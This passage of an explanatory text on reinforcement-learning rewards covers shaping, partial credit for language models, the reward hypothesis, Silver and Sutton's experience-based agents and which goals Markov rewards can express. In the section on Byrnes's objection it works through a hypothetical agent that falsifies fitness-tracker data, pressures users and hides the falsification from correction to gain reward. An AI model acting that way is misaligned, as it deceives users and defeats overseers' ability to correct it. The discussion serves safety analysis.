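If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the middle term disappears. It also disappears in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the policy does not affect the starting state, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking does not change.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the potentials along an episode are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the episode then ends with potential zero. The three additions to the reward are 0.25, −0.23 and −0.30. Their discounted sum is 0.25 − 0.207 − 0.243 = −0.2, the negative of the first potential. Any other route from the same start would also give −0.2.

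A designer can easily break the condition on final states. If failed episodes end with a potential of 0.8 for "almost there", the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and rewards the agent for failing close to the goal. The potential must also depend only on the state. The bicycle reward violated this, since any function of position that rises on the way to the goal must fall by the same amount on the way back.

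*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that for any other kind of added reward there are tasks in which the best policy for the shaped reward is not the best for the original. Such an addition can add different total rewards to two routes between the same states, and if the routes are otherwise nearly equal, the difference decides which one the agent takes. A designer who wants to use one therefore has to know something more about the task.

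### Shaping and the speed of learning

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how soon an agent finds it. Some learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start at the potential. Shaping is therefore a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess lets the agent tell a good action from a bad one after a single step, while a bad guess sends it in the wrong direction until experience corrects the estimates.

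Without discounting, shaping has no effect on GRPO. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If REINFORCE credits each action only with later rewards, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from their sum, which acts as a state-dependent baseline.

If all eight of a language model's attempts at a problem fail, GRPO needs a score that ranks some failures above others, and potential-based shaping cannot supply one. A score that ranks failures changes the objective, so the designer has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

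### Partial credit for language models

Several experiments from 2026 accept such a change. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. Many tasks were too hard for the model to complete at first, so nearly all attempts received zero under pass-or-fail rewards. Yang and colleagues instead set the reward to the number of a task's separate checks that the finished work passed, divided by 20. The model still received a single reward at the end, but a half-finished task now scored higher than an untouched one.

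The median task had 4 checks and the longest about 35, so solving a typical task completely earned 0.2. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed divisor so that harder tasks, which they had designed to have more checks, would count for more. Even within one task, this score can rank two policies in the opposite order from pass-or-fail scoring. On a task with 20 checks, a policy that always passes 15 earns 0.75, while a policy that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise averages 0.5. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the first earns 0 and the second averages 0.5.

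On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks kept out of training, a run with pass-or-fail reward raised the model's success rate from 43.8% to 47.2%. The main run, which gave partial credit, started at 49.4% after supervised training on successful examples and peaked at 64.0%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs also differed in their training tasks, their starting model and the use of a technique that keeps the model's internal routing consistent between sampling and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. The update method also mattered. With the same partial credit, a run using GRPO scored 51.7% after 10 updates and again after 20, while the main run, which used a critic, scored 56.2% after 10.

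Partial credit also encourages the agent to keep working, because it might pass one more check. In earlier runs with a smaller model, the number of commands per attempt grew out of control. In the main run the number doubled and then levelled off, but the trained model was much slower on the benchmark, using 94 turns per task, up from 32 before reinforcement learning.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed only the reward, in much simpler tasks. In one, a model had to produce an exact film quotation. The sparse reward required the whole quotation, with a small deduction for extra text. The dense reward was based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quotation.

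| Model | Success before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dense reward helped most where success was rare but not absent. But when Clay and colleagues trained models that had already practised the quotation, the dense reward produced fewer exact matches than the sparse one, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the quotation itself.

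The second task was a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model with 7 billion parameters solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a sparse reward and 92.2% after training with a dense one. For the dense reward, another language model checked each attempt for five steps of the solution. The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct answer earned 1. Later steps earned more to keep the model from learning to complete only the early ones. An attempt lost 0.3 if the model repeated itself to collect credit.

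The reward alone had a very large effect, but the designers had to know the solution to write the reward, and they tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. The experiment shows that accurate partial credit can overcome rare success, but not that anyone can write such a reward for thousands of problems.

Another result from the same task supports the other side of the dispute. Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer, so that it never solved the problem. Training with the dense reward then raised its average reward to about 0.6, while its success rate stayed at zero. They take this as evidence that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. However, an attempt with a wrong answer could earn at most about 0.6, so the model had collected nearly all the available partial credit without ever solving the problem.

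A language model can judge progress without a hand-written list of steps, which makes it a more general source of partial credit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated robot task involving a ketchup bottle, changing only the reward between conditions. The judge scored progress from 0 to 1 using ten images from an attempt, and training added these scores to the ordinary reward. On average over five runs, the robot needed about 1.8 times as many steps of experience without the judge to reach the same success rates. Its final success rate was 0.76 with the judge and 0.69 without it.

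By default, Kwok and colleagues added the scores only to successful attempts, so the judge helped the robot learn more from each success but did not help it achieve the first one. They also added the progress score itself at every step, not the change in it. Fifty steps at a progress of 0.9 would add 45 to an undiscounted return, whereas a potential-based reward would count that progress only once. Because failed attempts received no bonus, the robot could not gain reward by hovering near the goal indefinitely, but a slow success could in principle receive more reward than a quick one.

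In a second test, on mathematics problems, the judge compared the reasoning in 16 attempts at each problem, and its preference counted for a tenth as much as a right answer. Attempts can therefore receive different rewards even when all of them are wrong. The gain was small, with training needing about 10% fewer updates to reach the same accuracy, averaged over three runs.

### Starting from a pretrained model

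Random choices rarely succeed, but pass-or-fail rewards still work for language models because training starts from a pretrained model. That model has already learned from a huge amount of text, including many proofs and programs, and is right far more often than chance at each step. A modest advantage at each step multiplies into an enormous one over a whole task. The figures for the twenty-choice task are as follows.

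| Chance of making each choice correctly | Chance of getting all twenty right | Groups of 8 attempts with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 131,000 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |

Moving from 50% to 90% on each choice makes success about 127,000 times more likely. Training with sparse reward then only has to make a solution the model already produces occasionally more common, rather than find one from nothing. Each success also raises the chance of the next, so progress speeds up. In the quotation task, the model that began at 3.5% improved little for about 40 updates and then improved rapidly.

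Clay and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the models' initial success rates without changing the reward. They gave the model that began at 0.48% some supervised practice on the quotation, which raised its success rate to 14%. Training with sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%, compared with 10% without the practice. They also trained a model to avoid the quotation. Its success rate fell from 3.5% to zero and stayed there through reinforcement learning, which raised it to 99.9% without the avoidance training.

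Clay and colleagues go further and conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the original model. This contradicts a common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more frequent. Their results support their conclusion for rare behaviour but not for missing behaviour, because no model that started at 0% learned to succeed under either reward.

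Models with similar starting success rates can end up with very different results under sparse reward. One that produced the quotation 3.5% of the time learned it almost perfectly, while another that solved the mathematics problem 3.9% of the time reached only 10.2%. The models and tasks were different, however. A quotation has one correct form, so every success reinforces the same output, whereas successful solutions to a mathematics problem can take different routes and may have less in common for training to strengthen.

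## The view that scalar reward can capture any goal

Reward training works well on language models largely because pretraining has already taught them so much. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton expect reward to do much more than refine existing skills. Two claims support this expectation, and people often merge them. One is that a designer can express any goal as a reward. The other is that an agent pursuing even a simple reward in a world as complicated as ours would have to become intelligent.

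### The reward hypothesis

Sutton put forward the first claim, the *reward hypothesis*, in 2004. The hypothesis, as Taha gives it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives.

*Scalar* means the signal is a single number, so a designer with several aims must decide how much of one to trade for another. "Well thought of" is the vaguest part of the claim, because it doesn't define what makes a description of a goal good. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which reward matches a particular goal, or guarantee that an agent trained on that reward will adopt the goal.

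The case for the hypothesis is that a single number can express many kinds of goal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough* that it can represent weighted combinations of aims, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. If a kitchen robot earned 1 for each item it cleaned and lost 20 for each plate it broke, it would knowingly break a plate only if that let it clean more than 20 extra items. At the end of an episode, a trading agent could receive the square root of the money it made. A certain £50 would give a reward of 7.07, while an even chance of £100 or nothing would give an expected reward of 5, so the agent would avoid the gamble. If the reward were the money itself, the agent would be indifferent between the two.

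A person can also supply the reward, which extends the hypothesis to almost any goal people can recognise, even if they can't define it. But the person's judgement then specifies the goal, and the number is only the form in which the training algorithm receives that judgement.

Some researchers doubt the reward hypothesis or want to limit it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) tries to state exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

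### "Reward is enough"

Researchers have usually given each mental ability its own objective. They train vision systems to label images correctly, language systems to predict text, and systems that deal with other agents to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Silver and colleagues propose that one reward could produce all these abilities, because an agent needs them to earn that reward.

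Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. It must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. A more extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new technology and found a company. They conclude that the choice of reward may matter little for whether intelligence emerges. In a discussion published by AIhub, another speaker suggested to Sutton that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent. Sutton called this summary "not unfair".

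A reward can also teach things that a separate objective leaves out. An image classifier trained for accuracy treats mistaking a crocodile for a log the same as mistaking a log for a crocodile. For an animal, the first mistake can be fatal while the second only wastes effort, and the consequences also depend on whether the animal is walking or swimming.

The argument about social intelligence is similar. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. An agent that maximises reward learns to exploit such an opponent. Silver and colleagues add that it may also learn to bluff and hide information when other agents are learning too.

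Language is a harder case for Silver and colleagues, because models that only predict text had already made great progress with it by 2021. They reply that people use language to achieve things, such as selling a product or negotiating for food, and that reward would teach an agent to speak because speaking changes what other people do. They add that no collection of existing text covers every new situation. A community facing a new disease, for example, may have to work out how to talk about it.

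They make an exception for knowledge that is needed before there is any chance to learn it. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it can learn that lions are dangerous. Evolution has to supply such knowledge in animals, and a designer has to supply it in machines. They also accept that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. In Go, the final result alone was enough for AlphaZero to learn skills that earlier programmers had treated as separate problems, but a game of Go ends after a few hundred moves.

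### What could count as evidence

Each claim could be true without the other. Rewarding an agent for collecting pebbles might produce intelligence even if some human goals can't be expressed as a reward. And if every goal can be expressed as a reward, learning from that reward might be too slow to be practical.

The reward hypothesis is about whether a scalar reward can express any goal, so the relevant evidence is proofs and counterexamples. A clear goal that no reward expresses correctly would refute it. An agent's failure to learn would not, and an agent's success would show only that a reward exists for that particular task.

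Part of the claim in "Reward is enough" is close to true by definition. If earning the highest reward in some environment requires language, then an agent that earns it uses language. It is an open question whether simple rewards in realistic environments require such abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles, for example, might never need to talk to anyone if it had a good digging machine and an empty beach. It is also an open question whether an agent can acquire these abilities by trial and error. Both questions need evidence from agents and environments.

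One could test this by training an agent, without any human text, in an environment where communication greatly increases the possible reward. Success would be strong evidence for the claim, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because Silver and colleagues allow that a good agent may need undiscovered algorithms and do not guarantee how much experience it would need. Today's reasoning models are not such a test, because they could already use language before reward training began.

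Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward does not explain many of the activities the hypothesis covers, including learning, language and imitation. This objection is stronger against the claim that maximising reward explains intelligence than against the claim that intelligence could be built this way. A machine might learn language from reward even if children learn it mainly by other means.

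### Rewards from measured consequences

If many different rewards can produce intelligence, then an agent's intelligence does not show that its designer chose a good reward. The pebble collector would use its skill at persuasion and engineering to get pebbles. In 2021, Silver and Sutton mainly asked where intelligence comes from. Their 2025 paper, *The Era of Experience*, also considers how to make an intelligent agent do what its user wants.

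The paper calls for agents that learn mostly from their own experience instead of human data. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, these agents would keep adapting for months or years and use simulations to predict the effects of their actions. Silver and Sutton still think one simple reward might be enough for broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that such a reward does not obviously give people an AI they can steer.

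Silver and Sutton propose *grounded* rewards, which come from measurements of what happens in the world, such as costs, exam results, error rates or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish", exam results. The agent would maximise the current reward, while the network adjusted that reward more slowly to raise the satisfaction the user reported. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

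Suppose the daily fitness reward is thousands of steps plus hours of sleep. A moderate plan with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16. A demanding plan with 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 25, so the agent recommends it. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network makes each hour of sleep count five times as much. The moderate plan now earns 48 and the demanding one 45, so the agent recommends the moderate plan instead, without the user having to work out the right formula in advance.

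### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to pursue this programme at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company was incorporated in London in November 2025 and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is also backing it.

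In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable Intelligence says it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human data. It expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, add in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining or imitation, and that the company takes *The Era of Experience* as its guide.

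If such a system learned language, it would be far better evidence for "Reward is enough" than any language model has provided. But the result would depend on what the designers built into the environment. Huang and Lin write of "a world built to teach" the agent, and a carefully ordered series of lessons can contain a lot of human knowledge. The company also has to overcome the problem of rare success without starting from a pretrained model, and scientific problems, unlike opponents in self-play, don't get easier to match a beginner's skill.

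The Google Cloud announcement covers the company's ambitions and computing hardware, but not what the superlearner's reward will be or how people would correct it. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn from the consequences of its actions, but don't explain which consequences will count as good. On safety, Index Ventures, another investor, writes in *The Superlearner* that it "pushed hard on governance" and found Silver's answers reassuring, but doesn't report the answers. In September, the company confirmed its new hires to Kahn and declined to comment further. None of these statements includes a reward function that outsiders could examine.

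### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, criticized *The Era of Experience* in detail in 2025. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents trained mainly on experience could surpass people, and that they would probably need long-term goals to do so. But he objects that nobody has written down a reward function that would make such an agent safe to live with.

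Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent could find harmful ways to increase any of the measurements that Silver and Sutton list. An agent maximising a user's fitness scores over many years might do best by forcing the user to exercise. Making the reward adjustable does not help if every available setting has this problem. Byrnes compares a reward with 100 adjustable parts to a 100-dimensional snake pit, where a clever method of choosing where to stand is no use.

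In the fitness example, for instance, the agent might be able to falsify the tracker's data so that it records 30,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep every day. The false record would earn 38 under the original formula and 70 under the corrected one. It would beat both honest plans whatever positive weights the network gives to steps and sleep, because it has more steps than either plan and at least as much sleep. The designer could add the user's satisfaction to the reward, but the agent could then gain by deceiving or pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction.

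Byrnes also doubts that an agent trained this way would become considerate by itself. He thinks that people have innate rewards that make kindness and fitting in feel good for their own sake, but that nobody yet understands how these rewards work. Language models get much of their decent behaviour from human text, which a superlearner trained without human data would also lack. Ineffable's plan therefore depends even more on the choice of reward.

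In a talk that Byrnes criticises, Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that do not exist yet. Byrnes replies that *The Era of Experience* itself reasons confidently about future agents' abilities, and that the same kind of reasoning can apply to their motives.

### Whether people can correct the reward in time

Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a reward as problems appear. In a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the whole world with them. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress once it made too many paperclips, and would change what it was optimising. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

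Correction is a reasonable answer for the agents people train today. When the boat in CoastRunners drove in circles, its designers could see the problem, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes accepts this and expects the method to keep working for some time. However, it works only if somebody notices the problem before the damage becomes irreversible and the agent does not interfere with the correction.

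An agent with a long-term objective can have a reason to interfere. Suppose the fitness agent maximises its total reward over 100 days under the original formula. If nobody discovers the false data, it earns 38 × 100 = 3,800. If the user discovers it after ten days and secures the tracker, the agent returns to the punishing plan and earns 10 × 38 + 90 × 25 = 2,630. Keeping the user from finding out therefore increases its total reward by 1,170. One-day episodes would remove this incentive, but also the reward for long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

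This calculation shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training might not produce an agent that finds it. Byrnes's boldest conclusion assumes an agent that does. He thinks that, without new techniques, a powerful agent of this type that seemed kind would almost certainly be pretending. His examples make a strong case that the proposed rewards are unsafe to maximise, but they do not prove that every possible combination is, and they cannot justify near-certainty about agents nobody has built. He himself thinks a safe reward function probably exists, partly because some very capable people have good values.

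Silver and Sutton describe a process for improving a reward, but they do not specify a reward that would remain safe if a very capable agent searched for ways around it. Their process might find one while agents are still weak enough to correct, but only if the mistakes of weaker agents reveal the flaws that stronger agents could exploit. A flaw such as the insecure tracker might cause no trouble until an agent was capable enough to use it.

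## Which goals a sum of rewards can and cannot express

Silver and Sutton hope that people can correct a reward until it matches what they want. This can work only if a matching reward exists, and for some simple goals none does. For example, a robot may have to give a patient one pill a day, in either the morning or the evening. No reward that depends only on the time of day and the robot's current action ranks its possible behaviours correctly. Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on what a reward may take into account and on what it means to express a goal.

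### What it means to express a goal

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who receives only a reward. The reward expresses Alice's task if expected return ranks Bob's possible behaviours in the same order as Alice would. This definition does not cover whether training would make Bob adopt the task.

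The difficulty depends on how much of Alice's ranking the reward has to reproduce. If she wants one particular policy that takes one fixed action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes one that gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. However, to write this reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state.

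In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, for example, "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy, but it leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

Bowling and colleagues start from *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. They define a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles over histories, where a gamble gives each possible history a probability. The environment determines which gambles the agent's policies can produce, but does not affect the ranking.

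### Four axioms about gambles

Four of Bowling and colleagues' five conditions come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who can't decide between careers in music and medicine may violate it. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the musician would make music the better choice, but many people would still be undecided.

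*Transitivity* rules out cycles. A family that votes on its holidays can violate it. If its three members rank the options as beach, city, mountains; city, mountains, beach; and mountains, beach, city, then the beach beats the city, the city beats the mountains, and the mountains beat the beach, each by two votes to one.

*Independence* requires that a preference for A over B, or indifference between them, survives when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. A parent with one concert ticket and two children might not mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Independence rules out this preference, because the coin toss is only a mixture of two equally good outcomes.

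*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get £2 instead of £1 violates it. Few people are that cautious, since even crossing the road to a cheaper shop carries some risk.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if each history h can be assigned a number u(h), its *utility*, such that one gamble ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls this theorem the formal basis of maximising expected utility. The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best history and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other history is the probability p at which the designer is indifferent between that history for certain and a gamble that yields the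 best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a p exists.

### An axiom about time

A utility scores a whole history at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and adds them up. For this to work, a goal must also satisfy Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any step t and two possible futures, A and B. Putting t before both futures must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

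u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor may depend on t, but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, without using utilities. For example, when γ(t) is 1, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" must be as good as one between "t, then B" and "A".

Someone who usually prefers curry to pizza for dinner, but prefers pizza after having curry for lunch, violates this axiom. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove the difference in value between the two dinners, but it can't reverse which one is preferred.

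The resulting theorem is that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This formula follows from the axiom if B is an empty future with utility 0 and r(t) is the utility of t alone. The axiom then becomes u(t, then A) − r(t) = γ(t) u(A).

The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step, so a single fixed discount factor covers fewer goals. If the discount γ is always 1, utility is a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe a stricter condition, under which only the starting and final states matter. Chess and tennis meet it, but gymnastics and figure skating do not, because judges score the whole performance. Under this condition, utility is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, as in the shaping theorem without discounting.

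Psychologists have shown that people often violate the expected-utility axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of whoever pursues it, so a person can pursue a consistent goal inconsistently. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that all human goals are consistent.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

The robot with the pill acts once in the morning and once in the evening, and each time it can give a pill or skip it. Its state records the time of day but not what it did earlier. The designer accepts "give, skip" and "skip, give", and rejects "give, give" and "skip, skip".

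Write M(give) and M(skip) for the morning rewards and E(give) and E(skip) for the evening ones. The returns of the two accepted policies add up to

[M(give) + E(skip)] + [M(skip) + E(give)]

and those of the two rejected policies add up to

[M(give) + E(give)] + [M(skip) + E(skip)]

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so their sums are equal. If each accepted policy earned more than each rejected one, the first sum would be larger, which is impossible. Discounting the evening reward doesn't remove the contradiction, because it changes both sums equally.

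This is the main counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, with a pill in place of abstract actions. The goal violates temporal γ-indifference, because taking a pill in the morning reverses what the designer prefers in the evening. Markov rewards also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason.

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task that Alice might give: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. A ranking of histories can express tasks such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point in under twenty". The counterexample works for all three kinds.

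Whether a reward can express a set of acceptable policies also depends on whether those policies must be equally good. If the designer rejects only "skip, skip", no reward can give the other three policies equal returns and "skip, skip" a lower one, because the two sums above would no longer match. If the accepted policies may have different returns, a reward of 1 for each pill given is enough, since "give, give" then earns 2, the two single-pill policies earn 1 each, and "skip, skip" earns 0.

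### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or shows that there is none. For a set of equally acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each accepted policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, which are still unknown.
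2. Do the same for each rejected policy that differs from an accepted one in exactly one state.
3. Require all accepted policies to have the same return, and require this return to exceed that of each policy from step 2 by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

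The algorithm can ignore the other rejected policies because each is worse than some policy it has already checked. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is, and these improvements must pass through a policy from step 2 before they reach an accepted one. In the pill task, the largest possible ε is zero.

The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If the reward for each state must be 0 or 1, even deciding whether such rewards can express a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

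Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the pill task isn't an isolated case, but people don't choose their goals at random, so we can't infer much from it about how often real goals are inexpressible.

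The reward that expresses a task can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues construct two environments with the same states and actions, but the action that keeps the agent in its current state in one moves it to a different state in the other. Some reward expresses their task in each environment, but no single reward for states expresses it in both.

### Letting the reward depend on history

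An obvious fix for the pill task is to record in the robot's state whether it gave a pill in the morning. The evening reward can then be 1 if the day's total is exactly one pill and 0 otherwise.

Bowling and colleagues show that this works for every goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms. After a history h, the reward for the next step t is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

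Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history. Temporal γ-indifference is no longer necessary.

Rewards that depend on history require more memory. In a task with twenty steps and two options at each step, a reward that depends only on the current step and action needs 40 numbers, while one that depends on the full history may need a separate value for each of more than a million complete histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute them at all. The policy can need the same information as the reward. For instance, if a nurse sometimes gives the morning pill, the robot has to know about it before the evening.

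The state grows only a little when a short summary of the past is enough, such as one bit for the pill. A language model's state already contains the prompt and all the text so far, so a reward for the whole response adds nothing to it. But the grader then has to judge the complete response, and credit assignment becomes harder.

If a goal violates one of the four expected-utility axioms, no utility function over histories can represent it, and neither can any reward, even one that depends on history.

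### Several objectives

Designers often have several aims, such as safety, speed and low energy use, and can write a separate reward for each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their expected returns under these separate rewards only if the ranking uses a fixed weighted sum of those returns. Outside a few degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of giving one aim absolute priority, making the worst-performing aim as good as possible, satisfying as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one aim subject to a minimum for another.

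Memory helps with some of these goals. Suppose a delivery robot must make as many deliveries as possible without using more than 1 unit of energy on any day. Each day's history shows whether the robot kept to the limit, so the reward at the end of the day can equal the number of deliveries if it did and a large negative number if it did not.

Limiting *average* energy use is a different goal. Plan A makes 1 delivery with 1 unit of energy, and plan B makes 3 deliveries with 2 units. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Suppose that a coin toss keeps the robot parked on half of all days, whichever plan it has. A then averages 0.5 deliveries and 0.5 units, and B averages 1.5 deliveries and 1 unit. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no reward over single days can express the goal, with or without memory. Bowling and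 colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on averages can also violate continuity.

Absolute priority for safety also violates continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for an increase in risk, however small. A large weight on safety can have the same effect in some cases. If delivery times differ by at most 100 minutes and any two policies with different accident risks differ by at least 0.0001, counting an accident as more than a million minutes of delay always ranks the safer policy higher. But if the robot can choose its actions at random, two policies can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount, and no weight is large enough to guarantee that ranking.

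An agent may still be trainable on a goal that no sum of rewards can express. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constraints and strict priorities, and suggest using policy gradients to optimise any smooth function of several expected returns. These methods are still reinforcement learning, but they do not maximise a single expected sum of rewards.

### Attitudes to risk

The trading agent rewarded with the square root of its profit avoided gambles because each extra pound added less to its reward than the one before. Economists usually model caution this way, by applying a concave function such as a square root or a logarithm to the total.

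Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't do this in general. If two rewards rank every conceivable history in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. Taking the square root of each step's reward doesn't work either. For a trader who makes £9 and then £16, the square root of the total is 5, but the square roots of the two amounts add up to 7.

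The trading agent avoids this problem only because its reward comes at the end of the episode and depends on the total. An equivalent step-by-step reward would be the change in the square root of the running total, which is 3 for the first trade and 2 for the second, but the state would then have to include the running total. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such transformations are possible when each state can be reached by only one route, since such a state already records its history. They give this case less weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment.

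Other attitudes to risk violate independence, and memory is not enough to express them. One common method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. With a multiple of 3, a guaranteed £0 scores 0, while an even chance of £0 or £1 scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. The rule therefore ranks getting nothing above a gamble that cannot lose money. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the variance penalty is strong enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the random number, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to temporal γ-indifference and fix it by adding the earlier reward to the state. A reward can then make the best policy optimal, but no reward can reproduce the full ranking, because the variance penalty also violates independence.

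In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox as a reason to doubt that independence suits every goal. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who took the certain £1 million to prefer the 11% chance. A sum of rewards cannot express both preferences, but this counts against the reward hypothesis only if the preferences are reasonable rather than a mistake.

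### What an agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also study *modal* goals, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. An example is "always be able to return to the starting point", which the agent can meet without ever going back, as long as it keeps the option.

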